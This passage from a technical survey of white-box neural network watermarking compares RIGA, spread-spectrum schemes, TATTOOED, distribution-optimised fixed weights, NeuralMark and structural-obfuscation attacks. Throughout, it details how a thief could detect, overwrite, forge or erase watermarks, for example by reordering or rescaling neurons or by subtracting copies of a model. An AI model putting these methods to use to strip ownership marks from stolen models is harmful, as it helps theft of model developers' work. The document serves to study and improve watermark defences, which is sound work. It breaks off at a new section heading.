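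These results don't transfer directly to RIGA. Stock and colleagues changed the models after training to evade fixed classifiers, whereas RIGA hides the watermark during training, against a detector that keeps adapting. They suggest that a hiding term in the training loss could be more effective. However, some of their new classifiers succeeded without ever having seen an adjusted model, while Wang and Kerschbaum's attacker had a thousand hidden watermarks to learn from. A more demanding test of RIGA would train many detectors of different designs and report the best one, since a thief needs only one that works.

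Such a detector might also need fewer examples than the 2,048 models in the property inference experiment. Huster and colleagues tested theirs on models from a 2022 contest, with backdoors meant to evade detection, and reached AUCs between 0.87 and 1.0. They generally needed about 50 training models, and sometimes only 20. Backdoors change what a model does, so they may leave clearer traces than RIGA's watermark. The detector also failed, with an AUC of 0.52, on models whose data and triggers differed from those it had trained on. A thief who has to guess the owner's data and settings could have the same problem.

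### The cost of the reference models

Reference models for small networks are quick to train. Stock and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier in about 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 500 of them would take little more than an hour. Bellafqira and Coatrieux point out that training time soon becomes extreme as networks grow. Training ResNet-50, a common image classifier, takes about 14 days on one older graphics card, so 500 copies would take about 19 years. They add that it can be hard to find settings that let the model, the reader and the detector all converge at the same time, especially for very deep models.

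The cost is prohibitive for a large language model. At the $40 million that Yao and colleagues cite for GPT-4, 500 reference models would cost $20 billion. RIGA's results also come from models that were small even in 2021. The largest, Inception-V3, has more than 20 million weights, and current language models have thousands of times as many. These experiments don't show how well the hiding would work at that scale.

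An owner could save money by using the same reference models for every copy sold, or by fine-tuning each reference model from a single base model instead of training it from scratch. The second option is risky if the thief can also get the base model. Huster and colleagues found that subtracting a common starting model from the weights made their detector more reliable.

Property inference also takes the thief a lot of computation, which is why Bellafqira and Coatrieux ran their version of the attack only on LeNet. A thief who can't afford to train one large language model can't train the hundreds that the attack requires, so at that scale RIGA's owner would spend billions to stop an attack that the thief couldn't carry out. A more realistic thief would compare the stolen model's layers with each other, which is easier in a language model because it has dozens of layers of the same shape.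 The owner can prepare for that without any reference models by directly limiting how far the watermark changes the spread of the weights.

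## Spread-spectrum watermarks with a controlled effect on the weights

Two designs use a technique radio engineers call spread spectrum, in which the watermark is a random pattern of known strength. The owner can calculate in advance how visible the watermark will be, instead of training a detector to find out, as RIGA requires. Both designs use this to keep the watermark's effect on the weights within limits the owner chooses.

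### A pattern that only the key adds up

A spread-spectrum transmitter uses a pseudo-random code, shared with the receiver, to spread a weak message over a much wider band of frequencies than the message needs. Anyone without the code picks up what seems to be noise. Spread spectrum also resists jamming, because a jammer has to spread limited power over the whole band. *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) uses a version from mobile phone networks, in which many users share the same frequencies and each has a different code.

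In a neural network, the weights take the place of the frequencies. To hide one bit, the owner picks R weights and a secret sequence of R random signs, each +1 or −1. For a 1, the owner adds a small amount γ to every weight whose sign is +1 and subtracts it from every weight whose sign is −1. For a 0, the owner does the reverse. To read the bit, the owner multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results. The pattern contributes γ every time, or Rγ in total. The ordinary weight values, with standard deviation σ, mostly cancel under the random signs and leave a remainder of about σ√R. The signal is therefore larger than the remainder by a factor of

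Rγ / (σ√R) = γ√R / σ.

If γ is 0.006σ, this ratio is 0.6 for 10,000 weights, which is too low to read the watermark, but 6 for a million weights. Someone who uses the wrong signs gets only the remainder, no matter how many weights they add up.

Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) describe spread-spectrum embedding in networks as writing bits into a sum of the weights, each multiplied by a pseudo-random number. The 2017 scheme also fits that description, but its training process determines how far each weight moves, and the owner influences this only indirectly, through the coefficient on the embedding term.

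### Fixing the marked weights before training

Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022), in *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights*, reverse the usual order and write the watermark before training begins. They reason that an untrained network, unlike a picture, has no original content for a strong watermark to spoil, and that it has enough spare weights for the rest to adapt to a few unusual ones. As far as accuracy is concerned, the owner could store a very long message in a single enormous weight and keep that weight fixed during training. But the watermark would not be secret, because anyone would notice such a weight.

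The network's owner spreads each bit over S weights of ordinary size. For a message of l bits, the owner picks S·l positions at random and draws a secret number s for each. If a bit is 1, the owner sets its S weights to their secret numbers, and if it is 0, to the same numbers with their signs reversed. Training then adjusts only the other weights. The key consists of the positions and the secret numbers. To read a bit, the owner computes Σ sⱼwⱼ over its S positions. A positive sum means 1, and a negative sum means 0.

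Suppose S is 3, the secret numbers are (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and the bit is 0. The network then contains the weights (−0.8, 0.3, −0.5), and the sum is −0.64 − 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.98. If later retraining changes the weights to (−0.5, −0.1, −0.6), the sum is −0.67. The owner still reads the bit as 0, although one of the three weights has changed sign. Larger secret numbers move the sum further from 0, so the owner wants the marked weights to be as large as secrecy allows.

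### The distribution that looks most ordinary

To find that limit, Tondi and colleagues fix the average absolute value, α, of the marked weights and look for the distribution f closest to the distribution g of ordinary weights. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, D = ∫ f ln(f/g) dw, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as their samples become easier to tell apart.

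In the networks they examined, ordinary weights roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

g(w) = (1/2β) · e^(−|w|/β),

where β is the average absolute size of an ordinary weight. Substituting this into the distance gives

D = ∫ f ln f dw + ln(2β) + α/β.

Only the first term depends on the shape of f. It is the negative of the entropy, which measures how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is, so the least noticeable distribution is the one with the highest entropy for the given α. By a standard result, the exponential distribution has the highest entropy among distributions of positive numbers with a fixed average. Marked weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the least noticeable distribution is an exponential on each side of zero. This is again a Laplace distribution, now with average size α.

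Putting this solution back into the formula gives the price of a stronger watermark:

D = α/β − 1 − ln(α/β).

The distance is zero when marked weights are as large as ordinary ones, 0.09 when they are 1.5 times as large, and 0.31 when they are twice as large. The owner can therefore use marked weights of ordinary size without making the watermark less secret, and most of the tests used weights of that size.

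Real weights follow the formula only approximately. In three test networks with α set equal to β, where the formula gives a distance of zero, Tondi and colleagues measured 0.066, 0.082 and 0.678. The last figure is larger than the formula gives for marked weights twice the ordinary size. In the third network's marked layer, the variances of marked and ordinary weights differed by only about 12%, so most of the distance must come from a difference in the shape of their distributions. This suggests that the Laplace distribution fit that layer poorly. But the marked weights made up only about 2% of the layer, so they could barely change its overall histogram.

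The derivation also treats each weight separately. The owner draws the marked weights independently, whereas training arranges the others into useful combinations. Training adjusts the others until small changes to them bring little further improvement, but the marked weights stay frozen. An attacker who measured how strongly the loss depends on each weight might therefore be able to identify the marked ones. Tondi and colleagues leave this kind of analysis to future work.

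### Payloads and retraining

Their largest set of tests used ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The messages ranged from 256 bits to 16,384 bits, which is enough for about 2,000 characters of text. Test error was 5.1% without a watermark and between 4.8% and 5.5% in all but one of the watermarked versions. The longest message used 400 weights per bit, for a total of 6.6 million weights. These made up between 28% and 69% of the weights in each of eight layers.

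Smaller layers can hold fewer watermark bits. In a network that detects computer-generated faces, a 1,024-bit message with 18 weights per bit occupied up to 70% of its four layers and raised the test error from 0.55% to 4.4%.

Tondi and colleagues first fine-tuned the marked ResNet18 models for ten more passes over 70% of the original data, and every watermark bit survived in every setting. They then tried transfer learning, which means retraining a model for a different task, with 200 passes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

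| Message length | Weights per bit | Bits wrong after retraining on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 62 (24.2%) |
| 256 | 25 | 6 (2.3%) |
| 256 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 25 | 11 (1.1%) |
| 1,024 | 75 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 125 | 6 (0.1%) |
| 4,096 | 150 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 250 | 171 (1.0%) |
| 16,384 | 400 | 0 |

Spreading works because retraining pushes the weights that encode each bit in different directions, and these changes tend to cancel in a longer sum. However, the model with the longest message reached an error of 29.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.8% for an unmarked model trained on that task from scratch. Most of the other marked models ended up between 24% and 25%. A model with most of its later weights fixed in advance is apparently a worse starting point for a new task.

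With 256-bit messages, the same retraining left 44% of the bits wrong in the 2017 scheme and 51% in a scheme by Li, Tondi and Barni. The 44% figure conflicts with Uchida and colleagues' own test, in which every bit survived retraining on another image collection. The sums in the newer test were probably closer to the value at which a bit flips, since a 1,024-bit message in the 2017 scheme already had 4.6% of its bits wrong before any retraining.

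A 2021 design by Liu, Weng and Zhu did survive with a 256-bit message. It concentrates the message in a layer's largest weights and enlarges them further, which leaves visible peaks in the histogram of the weights. When Tondi and colleagues removed the largest weights from that layer, the watermark disappeared, and training for about a quarter of a pass over the data restored the network's accuracy. When they attacked their own design the same way, they had to remove so many weights that restoring accuracy took as much training as starting again, even though they assumed the attacker knew which layers carried the watermark.

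In their survey, Li and colleagues call a watermark robust if it survives ordinary processing and secure if it also survives deliberate removal. By that standard, these results mostly establish robustness. Tondi and colleagues did not test overwriting. The random positions should help against it, since an attacker who replaces a random tenth of the weights changes only about a tenth of those that carry each bit. *WaterMAS* (2025) uses the same basic design, keeping the marked weights fixed during training, but also makes the network's loss more sensitive to them. This limits how strongly an attacker can change them without harming the model.

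*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the distribution-optimised design among the foundations for watermarking language models, but Tondi and colleagues tested it only on image networks with about ten million weights. The main difficulty with large models is likely to be cost, because the watermark is added before training and each buyer's differently marked copy would require a separate training run.

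### Adding a pattern to a finished model

Pagnotta and colleagues' scheme, TATTOOED, avoids that drawback by adding the pattern after training. Uchida and colleagues lost accuracy when they altered a finished model, but their scheme used only a few hundred averaged weights. TATTOOED spreads each bit over a large part of the network, and one image classifier's accuracy fell only from 84.35% to 84.30%.

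The owner of a TATTOOED model keeps the unmarked weights and subtracts them before reading the message. This removes the large remainder they would otherwise leave in the sum. The owner also adds an error-correcting code, whose redundant bits make it possible to repair some wrong ones. After 1,000 further training passes over new data, the whole message was still recoverable.

Pagnotta and colleagues chose the strength γ by trial and error, and their account of the watermark's visibility isn't quite consistent. They show nearly identical histograms for marked and unmarked weights in a small digit classifier, with γ at 0.09 and a 152-bit message. Coding and calibration turn those 152 bits into about 500, each with its own pattern. By their formula, 500 overlapping patterns would move a typical weight by about 0.09 · √500 ≈ 2, many times the usual size of a weight in such a network. The strength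 they applied was probably much lower than 0.09.

### A strength tied to the size of the weights

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, choose the strength by formula. They study thieves who break into a data centre and smuggle out the weights of a language model over the network. Their forensic watermark gives each copy a 128-bit message that records when and where the owner used it, so that a leaked copy can be traced to a particular server and time. They placed it in a single layer and set the strength to

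γ = 6σ/√R.

This makes the ratio γ√R/σ equal to 6 for any number of weights. The owner can therefore make the pattern as faint as desired by using more weights, while the signal for each bit stays six standard deviations above the remainder. The owner doesn't need the unmarked weights to read the watermark.

With R = 1,000,000, the pattern for one bit changes each weight by 0.006σ. The pattern adds 6,000σ to the owner's sum, and the ordinary weights contribute a remainder of about 1,000σ. If the remainder follows a bell curve, it will reverse the bit about one time in a billion.

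Without the signs, an outsider sees only a slightly larger spread. Adding or subtracting γ at random raises the variance by γ², which is

36σ²/R = 0.000036σ²,

or about 0.004%. If the weights were a million independent draws from a bell curve, chance alone would make their measured variance differ from σ² by a typical factor of √(2/R), or 0.14%. The increase is about a fortieth of that, so the histogram of these weights would not reveal the watermark even to someone who knew which million to examine and what their variance should be.

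### The effect of a whole message

Recording a time and place takes more than one bit, so Brown and colleagues encode and pad their message to 640 bits and add one pattern per bit to the same weights. Together, the patterns raise the variance by 640 · 36/R, or 2.3%, and move a typical weight by 0.15σ. This affects the owner's reading of each bit only slightly, because the other 639 patterns lower the signal from 6 to about 5.9 standard deviations. But the 2.3% increase in variance is 16 times the sampling error, so someone who knew the positions of the watermarked weights and their original variance could detect the watermark from the histogram.

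The full message stays hidden instead because the positions are secret and the owner uses only a small part of the layer. If the million marked weights are a tenth of the layer, its variance rises by 0.23%. That is still more than the sampling error for ten million weights, but an outsider doesn't know the layer's original variance. Other layers are a poor guide because the variances of the layers that Tondi and colleagues marked in ResNet18 differed by up to a factor of five.

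The owner can reduce the added variance by using more weights. A message of L bits in R weights adds 36L/R of the original variance, so 640 bits in a hundred million weights would add 0.023%.

This calculation, like the earlier derivation, treats the weights as independent. An attacker who could predict a weight from its neighbours would only need to look for the pattern in the prediction error, where it would stand out more. Such prediction may be possible. Brown and colleagues found that they could compress the weights of Llama-3-70B, a large language model, to about 0.1 bits each with little error, which suggests strong regularities among the weights. RIGA's adversarial training could in principle hide a watermark from a detector that uses these regularities, but a calculation based on the variance doesn't account for them.

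### Fine-tuning and the training gradient

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the marked layer on 1.2 million tokens (word fragments) at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. Fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong before error correction, and they recovered the whole message. The signal-to-noise ratio changed very little, presumably because the changes to the weights again mostly cancelled out in the sum.

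An error rate close to 3% would still have been a problem. The code has 64 check bits, enough to guarantee the correction of about seven wrong bits out of 511, or 1.4%. At 3%, about 15 bits would be wrong, and decoding would have to rely on most of the encoded message being padding. Since the signal hardly weakened, the actual error rate was probably well below the reported limit.

They also kept the pattern clear of the gradient g, which sets the direction of training. Before adding the combined pattern Δw, the owner removes the part that points along the gradient:

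Δw − (g·Δw / ‖g‖²) · g

If two weights have a pattern of (3, 1) and a gradient of (1, 1), the part of the pattern that lies along the gradient is (2, 2), and removing it leaves (1, −1). A small step along this new pattern raises the loss through one weight as much as it lowers it through the other. For the same reason, the first fine-tuning step no longer moves the weights directly along or against the pattern. The owner estimates the gradient from a single batch of ordinary text, and the whole embedding takes about a tenth of a second on one graphics processor.

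This correction probably contributes little. A random pattern over a million weights is already almost perpendicular to any given gradient, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.001. The correction also applies to the combined pattern rather than to each bit's pattern, and the gradient changes during fine-tuning. Most of the robustness must come from spreading each bit over so many weights.

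The watermark test was also mild compared with the training a thief might do. Elsewhere in the paper, Brown and colleagues restored a heavily compressed model by training it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

### Comparing copies and destroying an unseen mark

A thief who also has an unwatermarked copy of the same model can find the watermark without a histogram by subtracting one copy from the other. The ordinary weights cancel, leaving the pattern and its positions. Two marked copies can be almost as useful, because Brown and colleagues reuse the same positions for every message, so copies from two servers differ exactly where their patterns differ. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists such collusion among the attacks that earlier weight watermarks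 for language models struggle to withstand.

The design by Tondi and colleagues is much less vulnerable to comparison with an unmarked model, because no unmarked version ever exists and a separately trained model differs from the marked one in all its weights. An owner therefore has to choose between a watermark that takes a fraction of a second to add but that anyone with the original model can remove by subtraction, and one that resists subtraction but requires a new training run for every message.

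A thief can also destroy a watermark without detecting it. Random noise would ruin the model before it removed the watermark. Even noise as large as the weights would lower the forensic watermark's signal only from 6 to about 4.2 standard deviations. A later watermark for language models includes a proof about this kind of Gaussian noise. Reordering the neurons of the marked layer works far better than adding noise, because the owner then multiplies most weights by the wrong numbers and gets only the random remainder.

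## NeuralMark: choosing the watermarked weights with a hash

Placing a watermark at secret random positions, as in the design by Tondi and colleagues, makes it harder to overwrite. But if the owner can choose the positions freely, a forger can search a stolen model for weights that already encode a message and claim to have chosen them in advance. NeuralMark, the static watermark by Yao and colleagues, removes this free choice by hashing a secret key to produce the message, which then determines which weights carry it.

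A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of bits that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, but changing one digit flips about half the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the input. NeuralMark uses one hash both to generate the watermark and to choose which weights hold it. Earlier watermarks used hashes for one of these jobs or the other. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the owner signs a known text with a private key and hashes the signature to obtain the watermark. In *HufuNet* (2021), a keyed hash determines where in the model each piece of the watermark goes.

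### From the key to the weights

The key K is a table of random numbers, as in the 2017 scheme. The owner hashes the whole table with SHAKE-256, a standard hash function, and uses the result, usually 256 bits, as the message b.

The owner then lists the weights of the chosen layer and pairs each one with a bit of the message, repeating the message as needed to cover the whole list. Weights paired with a 1 are kept, and those paired with a 0 are filtered out. The owner filters the remaining weights again with the same message until a fixed number of rounds is complete. Yao and colleagues use four rounds for image classifiers and ten for GPT-2, an early language model. Each round removes about half the weights from the list, so four rounds leave about a sixteenth of the layer's weights and ten leave about a thousandth.

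Finally, the owner divides the remaining list into stretches and averages the weights in each. The owner then embeds and reads the message as in the 2017 scheme, using these averages and the key's random numbers. A claim of ownership passes only if enough of the bits read from the model match b and b is the hash of K.

NeuralMark slows training and lowers accuracy only slightly. A pass over the training data took 25.2 seconds with NeuralMark and 23.6 without it. ResNet-18 reached 94.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the watermark and 94.76% without. On CIFAR-100, the largest drop in accuracy among nine other architectures was 1.3 percentage points.

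### How two selections drift apart

Yao and colleagues illustrate the filter with 16 weights, an owner whose message is 1010 and an attacker whose message is 0110. With the weights numbered 1 to 16, the filter selects the following for each message.

| | Owner (1010) | Attacker (0110) | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 | all 16 |
| After round 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
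| After round 2 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | none |

The overlap reaches zero this quickly only because the example is small. If the two selections are independent, each round halves the share of the owner's weights that the attacker also selects. That leaves 25% after two rounds, about 6% after four, and about 0.1% after ten. Yao and colleagues compared the owner's selection in ResNet-18 with those of five made-up watermarks. They plot the overlap for up to five rounds and describe it as falling towards zero, which is consistent with the roughly 3% that halving predicts after five rounds.

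A small overlap between the owner's weights and the attacker's protects the owner's averages. Suppose the attacker's training raises the average of one stretch of the attacker's weights. With four rounds of filtering, that training changes only about a sixteenth of the owner's weights in that part of the layer, so the owner's average rises by about a sixteenth as much.

### Why a forger can't work backwards

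A forger can easily train a key for the 2017 scheme because each number in the key has a known effect on the sums, so the training program can calculate which way to adjust it. In NeuralMark, any adjustment to the key also replaces both the message and the selection of weights. An adjustment that brings the sums closer to the old message is useless because the forger now needs to match a new one.

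Hashing the key would not be enough if the forger could still choose the weights. Yao and colleagues show this with a key that copies the selected weights, so each bit is the sign of one weight. In a small example from their slides, the hash is 01 and the model contains the weights (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.1). The forger selects −0.2 for the 0 and 0.5 for the 1, and both checks pass. With NeuralMark's filter, the forger cannot choose the weights this way because the hash determines which ones are selected.

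That leaves a forger to try keys at random. The preprint's threshold of 88.28% gives a random key a chance of about 1 in 2¹²⁶ of passing, slightly above the 1 in 2¹²⁸ that Yao and colleagues wanted. The version published in 2026 corrects this by raising the threshold to 88.29%, which requires 227 matching bits instead of 226. A random key can then have at most 29 errors, and it passes about one time in 2¹²⁹. Either threshold is high enough, because a forger who had tried a trillion keys per second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 2⁹⁸.

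The proof behind this bound has a gap, however. It assumes that the hash gives uniformly random bits and concludes that each one matches the bit read from the model half the time. That would follow if the bits read did not depend on the hash, but in NeuralMark they do, because the hash selects which weights are read. A random key will almost certainly behave as the proof describes, but the proof doesn't rule out a structured key whose readings tend to agree with its own hash. The experiment doesn't rule one out either, because Yao and colleagues checked only ten random watermarks and did not try to construct such a key.

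The hash also doesn't show when someone made the key. A thief can train a second valid NeuralMark watermark into a stolen copy, which then passes verification for both the owner and the thief. The owner can still produce a version that contains only the first watermark, but a timestamped commitment shows more directly whose key came first. *MeMark* (2026), a watermark for networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, requires the owner to make one before releasing the model.

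### Overwriting at rising strength

Yao and colleagues compared NeuralMark with three other static watermarks: the 2017 scheme, the 2021 design by Liu, Weng and Zhu that uses a layer's largest weights, and a 2024 design that adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. They trained marked ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-100. The attacker then retrained each model on CIFAR-10, with 100 passes over the data, while embedding a new watermark in the marked layers. The table shows the share of the owner's bits that could still be read correctly. The attacker's λ sets how much the new watermark counts in the loss. The owner used a λ of 1.

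| Attacker's λ | NeuralMark | 2017 scheme | Largest weights (2021) | Majority vote (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 48.82% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 94.53% | 54.29% | 96.48% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 53.90% | 49.60% | 59.37% |

Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 93.7% throughout, so the thief would lose almost no accuracy by carrying out the attack. The 2021 design failed even against the weakest attack. The other two designs would still have passed NeuralMark's threshold at a λ of 100, and only the strongest attack clearly separated them from NeuralMark. Results were similar in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

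If training proceeds in small steps, an attacker who uses 1,000 times the owner's λ ends up with sums only about 7 higher. In the loss these schemes share, the push on a bit that should be 1 is λ(1 − y), which shrinks roughly as λe⁻ˢ once the sum s is large. Multiplying λ by 1,000 therefore gives the same push at a sum larger by ln 1,000, or about 7. A typical bit in Uchida and colleagues' original experiment had a margin of about the same size.

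The attack did more damage at higher learning rates. At 0.005, five times the original rate, NeuralMark lost one bit, while the 2017 scheme fell to 73.04%. The table gives NeuralMark's results at each rate.

| Learning rate | Owner's bits read correctly | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 93.65% |
| 0.005 | 99.60% | 91.76% |
| 0.01 | 92.18% | 91.58% |
| 0.1 | 50.78% | 75.2% |
| 1 | 44.53% | 10.00% |

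The two highest rates remove the watermark but also destroy much of the model's value. An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. Yao and colleagues also call the model completely compromised at 0.1, which slightly overstates the damage because accuracy is still 75.2%, though few thieves would accept a loss of 18 points.

At a rate of 0.01, NeuralMark had about 20 wrong bits and tolerates up to 29, while the thief had lost only two points of accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested no rate between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the watermark drops below the threshold. They also seem never to have raised both settings together, since the two series of tests share the same result at a λ of 1 and a rate of 0.001. A higher λ at a rate of 0.01 might have brought the number of wrong bits up to 29.

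Overlap with the attacker's selection explains only part of this damage. Ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate, with no second watermark, made about 8 bits wrong. More rounds of filtering didn't reliably help. At a learning rate of 0.01, the overwriting attack left about 13 bits wrong with six rounds and 26 with eight, even though the expected overlap with eight rounds was only 0.4%. Yao and colleagues attribute the extra errors to fewer weights being left to carry the watermark. Each average then covers fewer weights, so random changes cancel out less.

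A more serious limitation is that the overlap is small only if the attacker uses a filter too. In these tests, the attacker appears to embed a NeuralMark watermark, which touches about a sixteenth of the layer. A second watermark spread over every weight would overlap completely with the owner's, no matter how many rounds the owner had used. It would not pass NeuralMark's verification, so it would not meet the paper's definition of a successful attack, which requires a valid counterfeit as well as the removal of the original. But a thief who only wants to avoid identification doesn't need a counterfeit. The tests show that two NeuralMark watermarks can coexist in the same layer, but they provide much less evidence about an attacker who ignores the filter.

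### Fine-tuning and pruning

NeuralMark kept every watermark bit after fine-tuning at the usual low learning rate of 0.001, in all eight combinations of network and new task that Yao and colleagues tried. The 2017 scheme kept at least 92% of its bits in the same tests. When the attacker retrained only the marked layers and the final classifier, NeuralMark still kept every bit, while the 2017 scheme fell as low as 70.31%.

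Averaging contributes much of this robustness. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, 96.87% of the bits were correct with averaging, but only 81.64% without it, which is below the threshold. Averaging helped even more against pruning. When Yao and colleagues set a random 60% of the weights in the marked layer to zero, 99.21% of the bits were correct with averaging and 78.51% without it. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 43.88% with averaging and 57.50% without it. Zeroing a random 60% of a long stretch of weights shrinks its average to about 40% of its former size but usually doesn't change its sign, and reading the watermark depends only on the signs of the sums.

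All these attacks were on image classifiers. For GPT-2, Yao and colleagues report that the watermark was readable and the text was about as good as before, but they don't report how well the watermark resisted attacks.

### Detection and reordering

Yao and colleagues did not run a property inference test like RIGA's. Their evidence that the watermark is hard to detect consists of the nearly identical histograms mentioned earlier. These are weak evidence, because the signal lies in the averages of particular groups of weights, which a histogram of the whole layer doesn't show.

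Detection would hurt NeuralMark less than it hurt the 2017 scheme, though, because identifying a marked layer doesn't reveal which sixteenth of its weights the owner selected.

NeuralMark's threat model omits function-preserving rewrites, and the scheme looks very vulnerable to them. The filter selects weights by their position in a list. Swapping two neurons moves their weights to positions where the message may have different bits, and adding a neuron shifts every later weight in the list. Selection errors in the first round then change the positions of the remaining weights in the second. NeuralMark averages along the list rather than across convolutional filters, so it lacks even the 2017 scheme's protection against simple reordering. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, trace the failure of many white-box watermarks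 under such rewrites to this reliance on position, and propose restoring the original layout before reading the watermark.

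## Rewriting a network without changing its outputs, and reversing the rewrite

NeuralMark is vulnerable to reordering because the neurons in a layer of any neural network have no natural order. Reordering is one of several ways to rewrite a network without changing its outputs. These rewrites leave the message in the model in scrambled form, and several research groups have tried to unscramble it.

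### Many sets of weights for one function

A small example layer has two neurons, A and B. Each multiplies its two inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A's weights are (2, −1) and B's are (1, 1). The next layer multiplies A's activation by 3 and B's by −1, then adds the results. For the inputs (3, 1), A's activation is 5 and B's is 4, so the output is 15 − 4 = 11.

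Suppose the owner reads one watermark bit from the four incoming weights with the key row (1, −1, −1, −1). The sum is 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the bit is 1. The table shows how three rewrites of the layer affect the output and the bit.

| Version of the layer | Incoming weights in stored order | Output | Owner's sum | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 1, 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B swapped | 1, 1, 2, −1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
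| B rescaled | 2, −1, 2, 2 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| A split in two | 2, −1, 4, −2, 1, 1 | 11 | none | none |

Swapping the neurons, along with their outgoing weights, changes only the order in which the next layer adds the same numbers. Rescaling doubles B's incoming weights, which doubles its activation, and halves its outgoing weight to compensate. Any positive factor works, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Splitting replaces A with two neurons whose activations are 5 and 10, each with an outgoing weight of 1, so together they still contribute 15. The owner's reader can't run on the split layer, because the key has four numbers and the layer now has six weights.

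A thief can also add neurons that don't affect the network's output, such as a pair with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 4 and −4. Many image networks normalise each neuron's result by subtracting a stored average and multiplying by a learned scale. In these networks, the thief can reverse the signs of the incoming weights, the average and the scale together without changing the result.

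All these rewrites preserve the output for every input, not just (3, 1), so a thief doesn't need data to check that the model still works. The neurons in a layer of 64 can be reordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and rescaling or splitting them adds more possible rewrites.

### Reordering every layer

A thief can reorder the neurons in every layer without harming the model, so hiding which layer carries the mark doesn't help. The 2017 scheme by Uchida and colleagues averages weights over filters, which protects the mark only partly. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) point out in *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness* that reordering the marked layer's own neurons doesn't change the averages, but reordering the previous layer changes the order of the marked layer's inputs, and therefore the order of the averages. DeepSigns, which reads activations, tolerates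 reordering in the previous layer but not in the marked layer.

With every layer reordered, the 2017 scheme read 49% of its bits correctly in one image classifier and 55% in another. DeepSigns read 62.5% and 68.75% correctly. These equal 10/16 and 11/16, which suggests a 16-bit message, and both scores are within the range of chance for a message that short.

### Results on nine published schemes

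Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, applied a combination of reordering, rescaling and sign changes to nine white-box watermarks published between 2017 and 2022. The messages they read afterwards were almost random. By their count, forging had been the most successful earlier attack on these schemes, working against two of the nine.

A year later, the same research group attacked the nine schemes in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* by adding redundant neurons to the models. These included image classifiers, an image generator and a photo-captioning network. The attack did not change their performance.

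Five of the schemes, including the 2017 scheme and RIGA, read weights, and two read activations. The two that read activations are also vulnerable, because a rewrite alters the numbered list of activations they read, just as it alters the weights. In the example, the activations (5, 4) become (4, 5) after the swap, (5, 8) after the rescaling and (5, 10, 4) after the split. After the rewrite, DeepSigns had 47.59% of its bits wrong, and the captioning scheme had between 52% and 57% wrong.

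The other two schemes use passports, which were designed mainly to stop forgers. A passport is a secret input that the owner feeds into a convolutional layer. The next normalisation layer scales each filter's output by that filter's average response to the passport, and a second passport sets the offsets in the same way. The signs of the scales encode the owner's message. To verify ownership, the owner puts the passport into the suspect model and checks both the message and the accuracy, since the network should work well only with the right passport. A forger would therefore need a passport that gives a convincing message and keeps the model accurate.

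This protects against forging but not against a rewrite, because each scale still belongs to a numbered filter. The DeepIPR scheme hid the message "this is my signature". After the attack increased the number of neurons by 50%, 51.25% of the message's bits were wrong and it read as gibberish, while the thief's version of the model kept its accuracy of 67.94%.

The attack disabled all nine published watermark readers, most of them because they couldn't process a layer of the wrong size. To get any message out, the researchers first deleted the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer had its expected size again. After this simple repair, one scheme did much better than the rest. It hides a QR code in the pattern of which weights a pruned network keeps, and the paper describes it as robust once the reader can handle the wrong size.

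A rewrite also takes far less computation than overwriting, since it needs only some random numbers and a little arithmetic. Adding neurons does make the stolen network somewhat less efficient. With 20% more neurons in every layer, a typical layer has 20% more inputs and outputs, so it holds 44% more weights. Reordering and rescaling don't reduce the network's efficiency.

### Why deleting the extra neurons is not enough

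The 2023 study also tested whether an owner could remove the redundant neurons before reading the watermark. Standard outlier detection methods often found neurons whose weights were all zero. They did worst on neurons made by splitting, whose weights look like those of the original neurons.

An owner who knows how the attack works can look for redundant neurons one layer at a time, starting with the first layer the thief changed. There, redundant neurons from the same group have incoming weights that are exact multiples of each other. The owner can merge them, add up their outgoing weights, delete any neuron whose outgoing weights are now all zero, and continue to the next layer. This procedure removed every redundant neuron, but none of the nine watermarks became readable. Their error rates, adjusted so that 50% marks the point of failure, stayed between 51.79% and 62.37%.

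The paper attributes this to rescaling. After the merge, the network has the right number of neurons, but they are still in scrambled order and the owner doesn't know how large their weights originally were. According to the paper, an owner who has the original marked model can recover both the order and the weight sizes by comparing the two models, though this takes some extra computation.

### Recognising neurons by their responses

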